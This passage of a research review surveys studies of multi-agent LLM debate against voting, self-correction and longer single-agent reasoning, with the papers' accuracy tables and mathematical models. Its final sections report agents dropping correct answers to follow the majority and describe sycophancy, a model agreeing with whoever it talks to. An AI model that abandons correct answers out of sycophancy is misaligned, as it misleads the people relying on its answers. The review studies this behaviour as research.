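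The grading method can also reverse the result. A program usually has to find the final answer in each agent's text, and it sometimes marks a correct answer wrong because it extracts the wrong part. Choi and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B on school math and extracted the answers in two ways. With the method from Du and colleagues' experiments, a single answer scored 66.2%, the vote 67.0% and debate 75.3%, which put debate about 8 points ahead of the vote. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to put the final answer in curly brackets, the scores were 87.1%, 94.0% and 88.7%, which put the vote about 5 points ahead of debate.

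Choi and colleagues suggest that mistakes of this kind account for part of the earlier evidence that debate beats voting. That is plausible for math, where the answer is a number somewhere in a page of working. But it doesn't justify dismissing all the 2023 results, because the biographies had no final answer to extract.

### Debate against self-correction

*The Cost of Consensus* compares debate directly with self-correction. Ten copies of a model answered a question and then revised their answers twice. In the debate condition, each copy read the other nine copies' answers and shortened reasoning. In the self-correction condition, each copy saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, the copies read reasoning about unrelated problems, to check whether a longer prompt alone would change the results. All three conditions ended with a vote.

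The table gives accuracy in percent. The exam questions came from college physics, college mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and accounting, so both tests mainly measure reasoning.

| Test and model | One answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard school math, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Hard school math, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
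| Hard school math, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Hard exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Hard exam questions, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Hard exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Self-correction beat debate in every row, by 1.7 to 27.6 points, and used a third to half as many tokens. Agents that read reasoning about an unrelated problem also did better than debating agents in five of the six rows. The researchers caution that the unrelated reasoning was coherent, so it may have reminded the agents of useful methods. Even so, it is hard to attribute any benefit of debate to the content of the other agents' arguments when arguments about different problems worked at least as well.

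The result seems to conflict with other findings about self-correction. Du and colleagues found that a single copy scored lower on exam questions after reviewing its own answers, and Wunderlich and colleagues found that repeated self-revision scored below a single step-by-step answer. The difference may arise because each agent in *The Cost of Consensus* had to give its first solution in at most four lines, so a second attempt could add working that the first had left out. The final vote among ten copies also helped, though not always by much. For Ministral on math, a vote among the ten first answers was right 27.7% of the time, so most of its rise to 48.3% came from revision.

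Some of the gaps are less certain than they look. Except for Qwen on math, each row is based on 100 questions, which the models answered in three separate runs. The significance tests treat these as 300 separate results, which overstates the precision because the questions were the same in each run. The gap can also depend on temperature. At 0.4, Qwen scored 66.7% on the exam questions with self-correction and 60.7% with debate. At 0.7, it scored 60.0% with self-correction and 61.7% with debate.

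A limit on answer length produced an even larger distortion. In an early run on the exam questions, with answers capped at 350 tokens, Ministral's debate scored 26 points below its self-correction. In the last round, 82% of the debating agents' answers were cut off before they stated a choice. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, the gap was 3 points. Capping every answer at the same length can therefore penalize debate, because agents write more when they have other agents' arguments to discuss.

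### Debate under a fixed limit on thinking

Another alternative to debate is to let one agent think for longer. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave one agent and several kinds of group the same total limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. In their debate, two agents answered separately and criticized each other, and a further step combined the results. The questions tested knowledge and reasoning together by requiring several linked facts, such as a film's director, that person's spouse, and the spouse's birthplace.

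The table shows accuracy in percent at each limit. The columns headed "all" show the average across two tests and four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other columns show results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on one of the tests, MuSiQue.

| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent, all | Debate, all | One agent, Gemini Pro | One agent told to analyze more, Gemini Pro | Debate, Gemini Pro |
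|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39.0 | 38.0 | 39.1 | 42.3 | 43.5 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 | 41.3 | 41.4 | 44.4 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 | 41.2 | 44.9 | 44.8 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.0 | 41.9 | 45.5 | 47.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 42.8 | 43.6 | 45.8 |

One agent did slightly better on average than debate at every limit shown. The gap was widest at 1,000 tokens and less than one point at 5,000 and above, perhaps because two debaters splitting a small budget each get too few tokens. Debate was ahead at 100 tokens, but the models produced almost no useful reasoning at that limit.

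The main exception is Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, where debate beat the plain single agent by 3 to 5 points at every limit in the table. Both methods had the same limits, but Gemini often stopped thinking well before reaching them, and debate led to more thinking in total because it calls the model several times. When Tran and Kiela told the single agent to list ambiguities and weigh interpretations before answering, debate's average lead fell from nearly 4 points to about 1.5.

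Tran and Kiela also argue mathematically that one agent should do at least as well. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything that a single agent has in view, including its own reasoning, and $M$ the messages that agents in a group pass to one another. The group produces $M$ from $C$. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that processing information cannot add to what it reveals about something else:

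$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

Here $I(Y;C)$ is the amount by which knowing $C$ reduces uncertainty about the answer. The lowest possible error rate for someone who sees $C$ is no higher than for someone who sees only $M$, because whoever has $C$ can produce the same messages from it and then apply whatever rule works best on them.

The argument is about ideal reasoners, and language models are far from ideal. The text of an arithmetic problem already contains everything needed to find the answer, so an ideal reasoner would never get it wrong, with or without messages. Real models do get such problems wrong, and having another copy check the work might help even if it adds no information. The argument also assumes that the messages are derived from information the single agent already has, but a different model can contribute facts that the first one never learned.

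Tran and Kiela acknowledge that the argument holds only if an agent makes full use of its context. To test what happens when it can't, they corrupted increasing shares of the text given to Qwen3-30B. With light corruption, a single agent did better than a group that worked through the question in stages. When they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones, the group did clearly better. The group divided up the work instead of debating, so the result gives only indirect support for debate on long or confusing texts.

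*The Cost of Consensus* also found that letting one agent write more can beat debate, though not on every task. On the exam questions, one copy of Qwen that was allowed to write up to ten times as much and told to check its work scored 66.7% using 619 tokens, while debate scored 60.7% using 17,401. On the hard math problems, the same approach scored 43.5%, compared with 58.8% for debate.

*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) compares a single answer, a vote of three and a debate between two agents, each limited to 960 written tokens, using Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B. On 300 MuSiQue questions, Llama scored 43.7% with debate and 40.3% with the vote, while Ministral scored 47.0% with debate and 49.0% with the vote. On school math, Llama scored 60.7% with debate and 83.3% with the vote. The split of tokens may partly explain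 this gap, since a debater's first answer could have only 192 tokens and each answer in the vote could have 320.

The methods again used very different shares of the same token limit. On MuSiQue, a typical debate produced 422 to 518 tokens, depending on the model, while a typical vote produced 26 to 117. Llama's gain of 3.4 points may therefore come from generating more text.

Hu and colleagues found a way to decide when a debate might be worthwhile that takes little compute. On the 74 questions where Llama's three independent answers all differed, the vote was right 16% of the time and debate 35%. For Ministral, the figures were 19% and 25%. When the three answers agreed, debate did no better than the vote with either model. Debating only when all three answers differed was 1.3 percentage points more accurate than the best single method for Llama and 1.7 points more accurate for Ministral.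 Both gains could be due to chance, but the rule required a debate on less than a third of the questions.

### Mixing different models

Most of these debates used copies of one model, which tend to make the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues think this is the main weakness of current debate methods, since people learn from discussion partly because they know different things. They report that every debate method they tried improved when each of an agent's responses came from a model picked at random from a varied set.

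Li and colleagues got less encouraging results. They compared groups of three agents drawn from several models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with groups in which all three agents used the same model. With Du and colleagues' procedure, the mixed groups averaged 72.9% on three text tests, the same as the best uniform groups and well above the worst, at 63.6%. With Liang and colleagues' procedure, the mixed groups scored 62.4%, compared with 66.2% for the best uniform groups and 45.9% for the worst. On the image tests, mixed groups beat the best uniform ones with only one of the three debate procedures.

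These findings are compatible because adding a better model to a group of weak ones raises the average even if the models learn nothing from each other's differences. Using the best model throughout was usually as good as a mixed group or better, but a mixed group is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which model is best, because it usually comes closer to the best uniform group than to the worst. To show that debate itself benefits from variety, researchers would also need to compare debate among mixed models with a vote among the same models, which Li and colleagues' comparison of mixed and uniform groups does not include.

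Mixing models of very different strength can reduce accuracy. Wunderlich and colleagues replaced some of the 70-billion-parameter copies in their mixture-of-agents with copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Three large copies in each layer scored 70.1%. A larger mixture with three large copies and two small ones scored 67.5%, even though it used more computation. When all five copies were small, the large model used in the last step could not make up for their poor answers, and accuracy fell to 52.9%, below the 64.3% that the large model scored with a single answer.

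### Larger and newer models

Using a better model can improve accuracy more than any of these procedures. Wunderlich and colleagues could not raise the small Llama above 53% on MMLU-Pro by voting, debate or any other method they tried, even with more computation than the large version uses for one answer. This does not show whether debate becomes more useful as the models improve.

The evidence is mixed on whether debate's gap with voting and self-correction narrows in larger models. With Qwen2.5-32B on school math, Choi and colleagues found that voting scored 94.3% and the best debate 94.0%, a much smaller gap than with the 7-billion-parameter version. With three copies of GPT-4, voting and the best debate were within a point of each other on all four tests. In *The Cost of Consensus*, however, debate fell further behind self-correction on hard math as Qwen grew, from 2.2 points at 7 billion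 parameters to 4.4 at 32 billion.

The strongest model in these comparisons is Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, so the results may not carry over to the best models of late 2026. Tran and Kiela's experiment is probably the closest guide to how those would perform, because its models, like most newer ones, reason at length before they answer. They can already consider alternatives and check their own work within one response, so a second debater helps only if it contributes something that more thinking by the same model would not.

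## Mathematical models of what debate can add

A mathematical model by Choi and colleagues may explain why a plain vote so often matches debate. In the model, reading other agents' answers sometimes makes an agent more likely to be right and sometimes less likely, and these effects cancel out on average. Later researchers have changed the model's assumptions, and in several of the new versions, debate can beat a vote. In most of these, it does so only if agents are better at recognizing a right answer than at producing one.

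### Beliefs as counts

The model represents an agent's belief about a question as a list of numbers, one for each possible answer. The numbers work like counts of past evidence. An agent with a count of 2 for answer A and 1 for answer B believes in A twice as strongly as in B.

The agent gives an answer in two random steps. It first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a standard way of picking several random shares that add up to one. Higher counts for an answer tend to give it a larger share. The agent then draws one answer according to those probabilities. The first step stands for the agent's uncertainty and the second for the randomness of sampling. Over both steps together, the chance of the right answer is simply its share of the counts. If there are $K$ possible answers with counts $\alpha^{(1)}, \dots, \alpha^{(K)}$, and answer 1 is right, that chance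 is

$$p = \frac{\alpha^{(1)}}{\alpha^{(1)} + \dots + \alpha^{(K)}}$$

After each round, the agent reads a set of answers, including its own, and adds one to an answer's count each time that answer appears. An agent with counts (2, 1) for A and B that reads two As and one B ends up with (4, 2). The larger the counts, the less a few new answers can change the agent's belief.

### What the model proves about voting

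The first theorem is about a vote with no exchange. It assumes that $N$ agents start with the same counts, that they answer independently, and that the right answer is more likely than any other. Let $\Delta$ be its lead over the most likely wrong answer. If $N > K/\Delta^2$, then

$$P(\text{vote is right}) \ge 1 - e^{-\left(\Delta\sqrt{N/K}\, -\, 1\right)^2}$$

This guarantee approaches 100% as the group grows, even if each agent is right much less than half the time. But the group must be large. Suppose a question has four options, and agents choose the right one 40% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time. The right option's lead is 0.2, so the theorem covers only groups of more than 100. With 400 agents the guarantee is 63%, and with 1,600 it is almost 100%.

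Choi and colleagues add a version of the theorem for groups of any size whose members are each right more than half the time, but its guarantee is also weak for small groups. For five agents that are each right 60% of the time, it guarantees only that the vote is right at least 9.5% of the time, while the actual figure is 68.3%. The theorem explains why voting works in principle, but the exact voting formula gives a better estimate for five agents.

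### Why debate leaves expected belief unchanged

The second theorem, on debate, applies when an agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief among the agents whose answers it reads, including itself. The agent's expected belief after reading the answers is then the same as its belief before. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale.

Take three agents that each have counts (2, 1), with the first answer right. Each is right with probability 2/3, and each reads all three answers. The expected number of right answers is two, so the expected new counts are (4, 2) and the expected belief is still 2/3. Any single exchange can still change the belief:

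| Right answers among the three | Probability | New counts | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7% | (2, 4) | 33.3% |
| 1 | 22.2% | (3, 3) | 50.0% |
| 2 | 44.4% | (4, 2) | 66.7% |
| 3 | 29.6% | (5, 1) | 83.3% |

The average of the last column, weighted by the probabilities, is 66.7%. The general proof is just as short. If the old counts add up to $A$ and the agent reads $n$ answers, it expects $np$ of them to be right, so

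$$\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{new}}] = \frac{pA + np}{A + n} = p$$

The condition holds when identical agents all read each other's answers. It also holds when each agent rereads only its own answers, so the model predicts that self-correction has no effect on average. It can fail when each agent reads only some of the others, or when the agents differ. If different agents all read each other and their counts have equal totals, the group's average belief still doesn't change. For example, agents with counts (8, 2) and (4, 6) start with beliefs of 80% and 40%. After one exchange, their expected beliefs are 76.7% and 43.3%, and the average is still 60%.

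The theorem describes each agent's belief, but a debate usually ends in a vote. In the example with three agents, a vote on the first answers is right 74.1% of the time, and a vote on the second answers, after the exchange, is right 72.4% of the time. Accuracy falls because all three agents have read the same answers and hold the same belief, so a misleading set of answers misleads all of them at once. If the counts were (1, 2), so that the right answer was less likely, the exchange would raise the vote's accuracy from 25.9% to 27.6%. The model therefore predicts that debate will do a little worse than a vote on the first answers when agents usually get the question right.

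### Tests of the counting model

The model's result depends on the assumption that agents count answers and learn nothing from the reasons, so a careful proof counts the same as a wild guess. Two findings from other experiments conflict with this assumption. Du and colleagues' agents did better on exam questions when they read each other's reasoning than when they saw only final answers. In *The Cost of Consensus*, self-correction raised one model's accuracy on hard math far above that of a vote on its first answers.

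The model also leaves out an easy way for agents to improve. In the example, an agent that always switched to the most common of the three answers would raise its accuracy from 66.7% to 74.1% after one exchange, without understanding any argument. Its accuracy would then equal that of the vote.

Choi and colleagues tested the prediction by tracking the average accuracy of five debating agents over five rounds. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy stayed at about 80% on medical questions and rose from 82.3% to 83.4% on commonsense questions. They describe the curves as essentially flat. On formal logic, however, accuracy fell in every round, from 49.4% to 40.5%. The agents were identical and all read each other's answers, and the theorem predicts no change in that case. There were only 126 questions, but the steady fall suggests that debate did some harm.

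The curves may also omit the exchange that lowered accuracy most. A single copy of Qwen scored 81.4% on arithmetic and 87.1% on school math, while the debating agents averaged 54.0% and 77.4% in round one. Choi and colleagues number the initial answers as round zero, so round one is probably the first round of debate. On the other five tests, the round-one average was within two points of the single copy's score. For this model, the counting theory fits most of the multiple-choice tests but not the math.

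A more direct test by Choi and colleagues fits the theory better. They repeated individual rounds of debate five times from the same earlier answers, using the formal logic questions and agents that each read only some of the others' answers. Average accuracy changed by at most 2.3 points.

They also built a variant, called an oracle because it needs the answer key, to measure how much debate could improve accuracy if agents never abandoned a right answer. Once an agent gives the right answer, the program keeps that answer fixed for the remaining rounds. After five rounds, Qwen averaged 82.9% across the seven tests with this variant, compared with about 71% with ordinary debate and 76.9% with a vote.

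No one could use this variant in practice, and it exaggerates what better debating could achieve. An agent guessing at random among four options would be right 76% of the time if it had five guesses and the program kept the first right one. Even with the lock, debate scored 94% on arithmetic, while the vote scored 99%. The agents had presumably abandoned some right answers before the lock took effect, because locking the initial answers would have preserved every right majority.

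Two variants use the majority answer instead of the answer key. In one, agents keep any answer that matched the majority in the previous round. In the other, they adopt the majority answer 30% of the time. Each averaged 76.3% over two rounds, up from about 73% for ordinary debate but still just below the vote. Following the majority preserves nearly all of the vote's accuracy but does not improve on it.

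### Answers as evidence

Agents can do better than the counting model allows if they treat each other's responses as evidence about the question. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *Statistical Scouting*, prove that debate then beats a vote under certain conditions. In their model, each question comes from a hidden idea, called a latent concept. In their example, the question is who won the 2021 Formula 1 drivers' championship, and the concept includes knowing what happened that season.

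An agent can't observe the concept directly, so it infers it from the question $x$ and the responses $z_1, \dots, z_n$ using Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_n) \propto P(\theta)\, P(x \mid \theta) \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is a possible concept. The agent multiplies its prior belief in each concept by how well that concept fits the question and each response. A response that fits the right concept therefore moves the agent toward that concept.

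Hu and colleagues assume that

- an agent is more likely to answer correctly under the right concept than under any other,
- the question itself fits the right concept best,
- agents give every concept some chance of being right,
- responses are independent of each other once the concept is fixed, and
- at least one initial response fits the right concept better than any other.

Some of these conditions are hard to meet. A question that leads models to repeat a popular myth may fit the wrong concept best. Agents that copy each other do not respond independently. One good response is also not enough, because in the formula six that fit a wrong concept can easily outweigh one that fits the right concept.

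Their own experiments give mixed support. Groups of seven agents either voted immediately or debated for up to ten rounds, which requires far more answers than voting. Across 22 combinations of model and test, debate did better than voting in 15, worse in 6 and the same in 1. The largest gain was 4.1 points and the largest loss was 7.8. On TruthfulQA, which tests common falsehoods, debate did better by 1.4 to 2.3 points with three models and worse by 3.9 with the fourth.

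Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that the two theories are compatible, because debate is neutral when similar agents exchange similar answers but can help when one agent has something useful that the others lack. Their system therefore has a lead agent answer first and consults others only if the token probabilities in that answer suggest the lead agent is unsure.

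There is a proven minimum to how much accuracy a lead agent gains by consulting other agents when it is unsure. Suppose it is unsure on 30% of questions, an agent it consults has a good response on half of those, and reading a good response raises accuracy by 20 points. Overall accuracy then rises by at least 3 points. But the proof assumes that good responses help and that consultation does no harm when there are none. The main dispute is whether these assumptions hold for real agents.

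### How similar models settle on a shared mistake

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, used the same formula to show why debates among similar models tend to settle on the majority opinion, even when it is a common misconception.

Suppose an agent starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favor of the right concept. It then reads several responses that reflect a misconception, each twice as likely under the wrong concept as under the right one. Two such responses bring the odds down to even. Five bring them down to 1 to 8, which gives the right concept a probability of about 11%. The agent treats each response as independent evidence, even though copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

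Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of identical agents grows, the chance that another round of debate changes their favored concept falls toward zero. They also prove that as the number of similar responses grows, the concept they share comes to determine the next response, outweighing the other responses and even the question. Their third result is that the group's expected accuracy falls as more agents share a misconception. Adding more models doesn't necessarily help, because different models often learn from much of the same text and can pick up the same false belief.

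One experiment tested whether models follow the majority by having some of 11 agents argue for a randomly chosen target answer while the rest argued for a different one. The more responses supported the target, the more likely a model was to repeat it in the next round. Since the target was random, this measures the effect of repetition and not of better arguments.

They also tried to correct the problem by removing responses that were too similar or had little to do with the question, and asking a model to find and correct misconceptions in the rest. On TruthfulQA, one copy of GPT-3.5 scored 61%, six copies in ordinary debate scored 63%, and six copies in debate with these changes scored 69%. With six copies of Llama 3, both kinds of debate scored 55%. Correcting misconceptions requires several extra model calls for each debater, and the main results do not include a majority vote, so it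 is unclear whether using those calls to generate more independent answers would have worked better.

### Weighting answers by confidence

Another way to change the counting model is to give some answers more weight. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each agent states its confidence from 0 to 10, and the others weight its answer accordingly. If more confident answers are right more often, the expected belief in the right answer rises during debate.

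Suppose that in the earlier example, right answers count fully and wrong ones count half. After one exchange, the expected belief rises from 66.7% to 72.0%, and a vote on the new answers is right 79.7% of the time instead of 74.1%. But a weighted vote on the first answers, with no debate, would be right 85.2% of the time if ties are settled at random. So debate isn't necessarily the best way to use confidence, even when confidence is informative.

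Language models often state high confidence in wrong answers, so Zhu and colleagues trained two small models to give more accurate confidence scores and to use the scores of others. They compared debate among the trained models with a majority vote on six tests. From the results they report, debate beat the vote by an average of about 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. On MMLU, the broadest test of knowledge, the gains were 0.5 and 0.9 points. The vote appears to have used the original models, so some of the gain may come from training on similar questions.

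They also tried starting debates with more varied answers, by generating ten and keeping the five that differed most. This made it much more likely that at least one starting answer was right (91% for Qwen, up from 79%). But the proof that this improves debate assumes that more distinct starting answers never make success less likely. That may be false, because choosing for variety discards repeated answers, which are more often right. With both models, debates with varied starting answers scored about 2 points below a plain vote on MMLU.

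### Supplying a right answer and recognizing it

*When Debate Helps* treats these as two separate problems. At least one agent has to supply the right answer, and the group then has to recognize it even if most agents disagree. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, divide questions into those where the vote is right (a share $v$), those where some agent has the right answer but loses the vote ($h$), and those where no agent has it ($n$). They call $h$ the recoverable headroom. Debate's gain over the vote is then

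$$\text{gain} = hR + nI - vL$$

where $R$ is the fraction of outvoted right answers that debate recovers, $I$ is the fraction of questions on which it finds a right answer no agent had at first, and $L$ is the fraction of right votes that it spoils. The formula is true by definition and depends on no theory of how agents think. It also shows why debate struggles on easy tests, where $v$ is large and even a small $L$ can cancel the gains.

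In one of their experiments, four variants of the small model Qwen3-4B answered 300 exam questions. At least one agent initially had the right answer on 252 questions, but the vote got only 217 of these right and missed the other 35. After five rounds of debate and a final judging step, the group was right on 229, a net gain of 12. By the fifth round, at least one agent had the right answer on only 229 questions, so there were no outvoted right answers left to recover.

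The researchers made these variants by adding small random changes to the model's weights and choosing four that tended to solve different questions. In separate repeated tests with two models, choosing variants this way raised average accuracy by 1 to 2 points over ordinary debate.

Ordinary debate also beat a vote among 20 samples. It averaged 74.8% to the vote's 71.6% with Qwen3-4B, and 60.1% to 58.2% with OLMo3-7B. But most of debate's lead with Qwen comes from a test of 60 questions on morality, where debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. On the other seven tests, its lead averages 0.8 points. The vote won three of the four comparisons on math.

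Debate itself seems to have added about 2 percentage points of accuracy beyond the effect of the final judging step. Applying that step to the agents' first answers raised accuracy from 76.1% to just 76.5%. Applying it after two rounds of debate gave 78.3%, and after three rounds, 78.5%. These figures come from four groups of agents on five tests.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether agents respond to reasons as well as to the number of agents giving an answer. They took arguments for right and wrong answers, removed every mention of the answer, and matched the arguments in length. Agents rated the right answer as more likely after reading the argument for it than after reading the argument for a wrong answer. This is good evidence against the assumption that agents only count answers, but weaker evidence that they can tell good arguments from bad ones, because an agent that accepted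 any argument it read would show the same difference.

The amount of judgment an agent needs has a precise threshold. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add a term to the counting model for what an agent concludes from its own examination of the arguments, which they call private critique. Let $m$ be the total weight of this critique and $b$ the part of it that the agent is expected to give to the right answer. If the old counts add up to $A$ and the agent adds a total weight of $C$ in this round, including the critique, then

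$$\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{new}}] = p + \frac{b - mp}{A + C}$$

Debate improves expected belief only if $b/m$ is greater than $p$, meaning that the critique has to favor the right answer more strongly than the agent already does. Zhao and colleagues derive the same threshold in their own model.

Suppose an agent has counts of (2, 1), with two for the right answer, and reads three answers plus a critique that adds one more count. If the critique favors the right answer 80% of the time, the agent's expected belief in that answer rises from 66.7% to 68.6%. If the critique is right only 60% of the time, the expected belief falls to 65.7%, even though the critique is right more often than not. An agent that is already right 95% of the time would benefit only from critiques that are right more than 95% of the time.

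The model also predicts that the gains shrink over time. The counts grow every round, so later critiques have less effect. Agents that read the same arguments also become more alike, which weakens the final vote. Debate may therefore improve accuracy for a round or two and then reduce it. Liu and colleagues saw this pattern on three of their four math tests.

### Training agents to debate

If critique is the limiting factor, training models to judge arguments should make debate more useful. Liu and colleagues trained three small Qwen models to solve math problems, then showed each model two of its own solutions to the same problem and rewarded it for reaching the right answer. The comparison models received only the usual training in solving problems alone. After training, five copies of each model debated for one exchange on four sets of math problems. The table shows average accuracy in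 percent.

| Model and training | Vote of five | Debate | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, usual training | 32.8 | 33.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, debate training | 34.1 | 35.8 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, usual training | 52.8 | 52.9 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, debate training | 54.2 | 57.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, usual training | 54.2 | 53.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, debate training | 56.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 |

The gain from debate grew with all three models, as the theory predicts. The results are less useful for deciding between debate and a vote, because the debates used ten answers and the votes five. A vote over ten answers would have been the fairest comparison. The trained 8-billion-parameter model averaged 65.0% with a vote over 32 answers per problem on three of the tests and four on the other. That is higher than its debate score, but the vote used more answers than the debate on three of the four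 tests.

Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, used debate to train a model that then works alone. They first found that agents often dropped right answers for wrong ones that other agents stated confidently. So they prompted each agent to explain why its answer might be wrong, point out a flaw in two other agents' reasoning, and change its answer only if it could add a new step. They then trained the model on the debates without an answer key, rewarding it mainly for matching the answer the agents had agreed on.

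Training raised accuracy on GSM-Plus, a harder set of school math problems, by an average of 8.92 points across six models. Working alone, the trained models also beat three debating agents on GSM-Plus by an average of 2.4 points. On GSM8K, the easier set, training raised accuracy by an average of about 3 points, though one model lost 2.4 points. A single round of training produced nearly all of the improvement.

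Srivastava and colleagues compared the trained models mainly with the original models and with untrained models in debate. These comparisons don't show whether debate was necessary, because training on the majority answer among independent samples might have worked as well.

The gains from training are mainly in reasoning. Liu and colleagues tested only math. Srivastava and colleagues also included school science and commonsense questions. On ARC-Challenge, the set of science questions that comes closest to testing factual knowledge, their six models improved by about 3 points on average, with changes ranging from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 8.9. A model can learn from examples of its own work to find a faulty step in a calculation, but if all the debating copies make the same factual error, rewarding a model for agreeing with them would reinforce it.

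## What debating models do when they read each other

A debate's final score does not show how many answers changed along the way, because some agents correct wrong answers while others abandon right ones. Several studies therefore follow every agent's answer from round to round. Two rates matter. The correction rate, $c$, is the share of wrong answers that agents replace with right ones. The abandonment rate, $a$, is the share of right answers that agents replace with wrong ones. If a share $p$ of the answers is right before an exchange, the share afterwards is

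$$p_{\text{new}} = p(1-a) + (1-p)c$$

Suppose agents give 100 answers, and 80 are right. After an exchange, they correct half of the 20 wrong answers and abandon one in eight of the 80 right ones. That makes 10 corrections and 10 losses, so the score is still 80, although a reader of the transcripts could find 10 examples of debate fixing a mistake. If only 40 answers had been right at the start, the same rates would have produced 30 corrections and 5 losses, and the score would have risen to 65.

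*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five copies of GPT-4o on 4,900 exam questions from MMLU-Pro. When the copies disagreed, each answered again, either after rereading only its own answer or after a round of debate, in which it read the others' answers and reasoning. The majority answer was right only after debate on 107 questions and right only after rereading on 107 others. Both methods therefore scored 77.35%, but debate used 57% more tokens.

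### Changes that need no debate

The copies disagreed on about a fifth of the questions. For these, Hao and colleagues compared three conditions, each starting from the same first answers:

| What each copy saw | Answers changed (%) | Copies right, disputed questions (%) | Vote right, all questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first answers) | n/a | 36.9 | 76.2 |
| Its own answer | 37.0 | 42.2 | 77.4 |
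| The others' choices too | 46.8 | 44.5 | 77.2 |
| The others' choices and reasoning | 50.6 | 45.9 | 77.4 |

Copies that reread only their own answers still changed more than a third of them. Without this control, researchers would count all those changes as effects of debate. These copies corrected 22% of their wrong answers and abandoned 24% of their right ones. Their average accuracy still rose because they had started with 1.7 times as many wrong answers as right ones.

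Reading the others' answers made the average copy more accurate but did not improve the vote, probably because many copies switched to an answer that already had a majority. This makes more copies right without changing which answer wins.

### Losses on common-sense questions

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that debate often made groups less accurate. They formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and followed Du and colleagues' procedure. The questions came from CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), MMLU (exam questions) and GSM8K (school math problems). The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each group gained or lost between a vote on its first answers and a vote after two exchanges.

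| Group | CommonsenseQA | Exam questions | School math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Three Llama | −4.4 | −3.8 | −3.4 |
| Three Mistral | −5.0 | −9.2 | +2.8 |
| Two GPT, one Llama | −0.8 | −1.6 | +1.0 |
| One GPT, two Llama | −1.8 | +3.0 | +4.4 |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| One GPT, two Mistral | −3.0 | −7.0 | −2.4 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | −8.0 | −8.2 | −6.8 |
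| One Llama, two Mistral | −6.6 | −12.0 | +3.8 |
| One of each | −1.2 | +5.6 | +3.4 |

All ten groups lost accuracy on CommonsenseQA. Many of the smaller changes could be chance, since each run used 100 questions and the scores have standard errors of up to about 4 points. The ten losses are also not independent, because the groups share the same three models. But the comparison favored debate, which used nine answers per question while the vote used three.

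The type of question may explain the pattern. One CommonsenseQA item asks what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and the options include "wearing out", "falling apart" and "disintegrating". More than one of these could be defended. An agent that picked the expected option can't use a calculation to defend it when another agent argues for a near-synonym. In school math, where agents can check each other's steps, six of the ten groups improved. Wynn and colleagues did not test this explanation.

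Overall, Wynn and colleagues' agents abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones, and agents that had kept a right answer through the first exchange were more likely to give it up in the second. One suspected cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to. To counter it, the researchers told the agents to maximize a payoff that they would earn only for a correct answer. The agents did not abandon significantly fewer right answers, and in many cases they abandoned more. This doesn't rule out sycophancy, but it suggests that asking for correct answers is not enough to stop agents from abandoning them.

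*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025), by Yao, Shang and colleagues, studied sycophancy in debate more directly. According to Qian, it gave agents different personas and measured how often they dropped a correct position during a disagreement. Wynn and colleagues report that it found agents disagreed less as a debate went on, and that this decline correlated with falling accuracy. The correlation does not establish the cause, because a group that settles on a wrong answer for any reason will also disagree less.

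### Agents in the minority

How likely an agent is to give up a right answer depends heavily on how many other agents share it. In Wynn and colleagues' debates, an agent was most likely to switch from right to wrong when no other agent agreed with it.

Hao and colleagues tested the effect of how many other agents were right, using the answer key to construct the four other agents' answers. GPT-4o was right 5.6% of the time when none of the four was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were. A single right answer among three wrong ones therefore made little difference.

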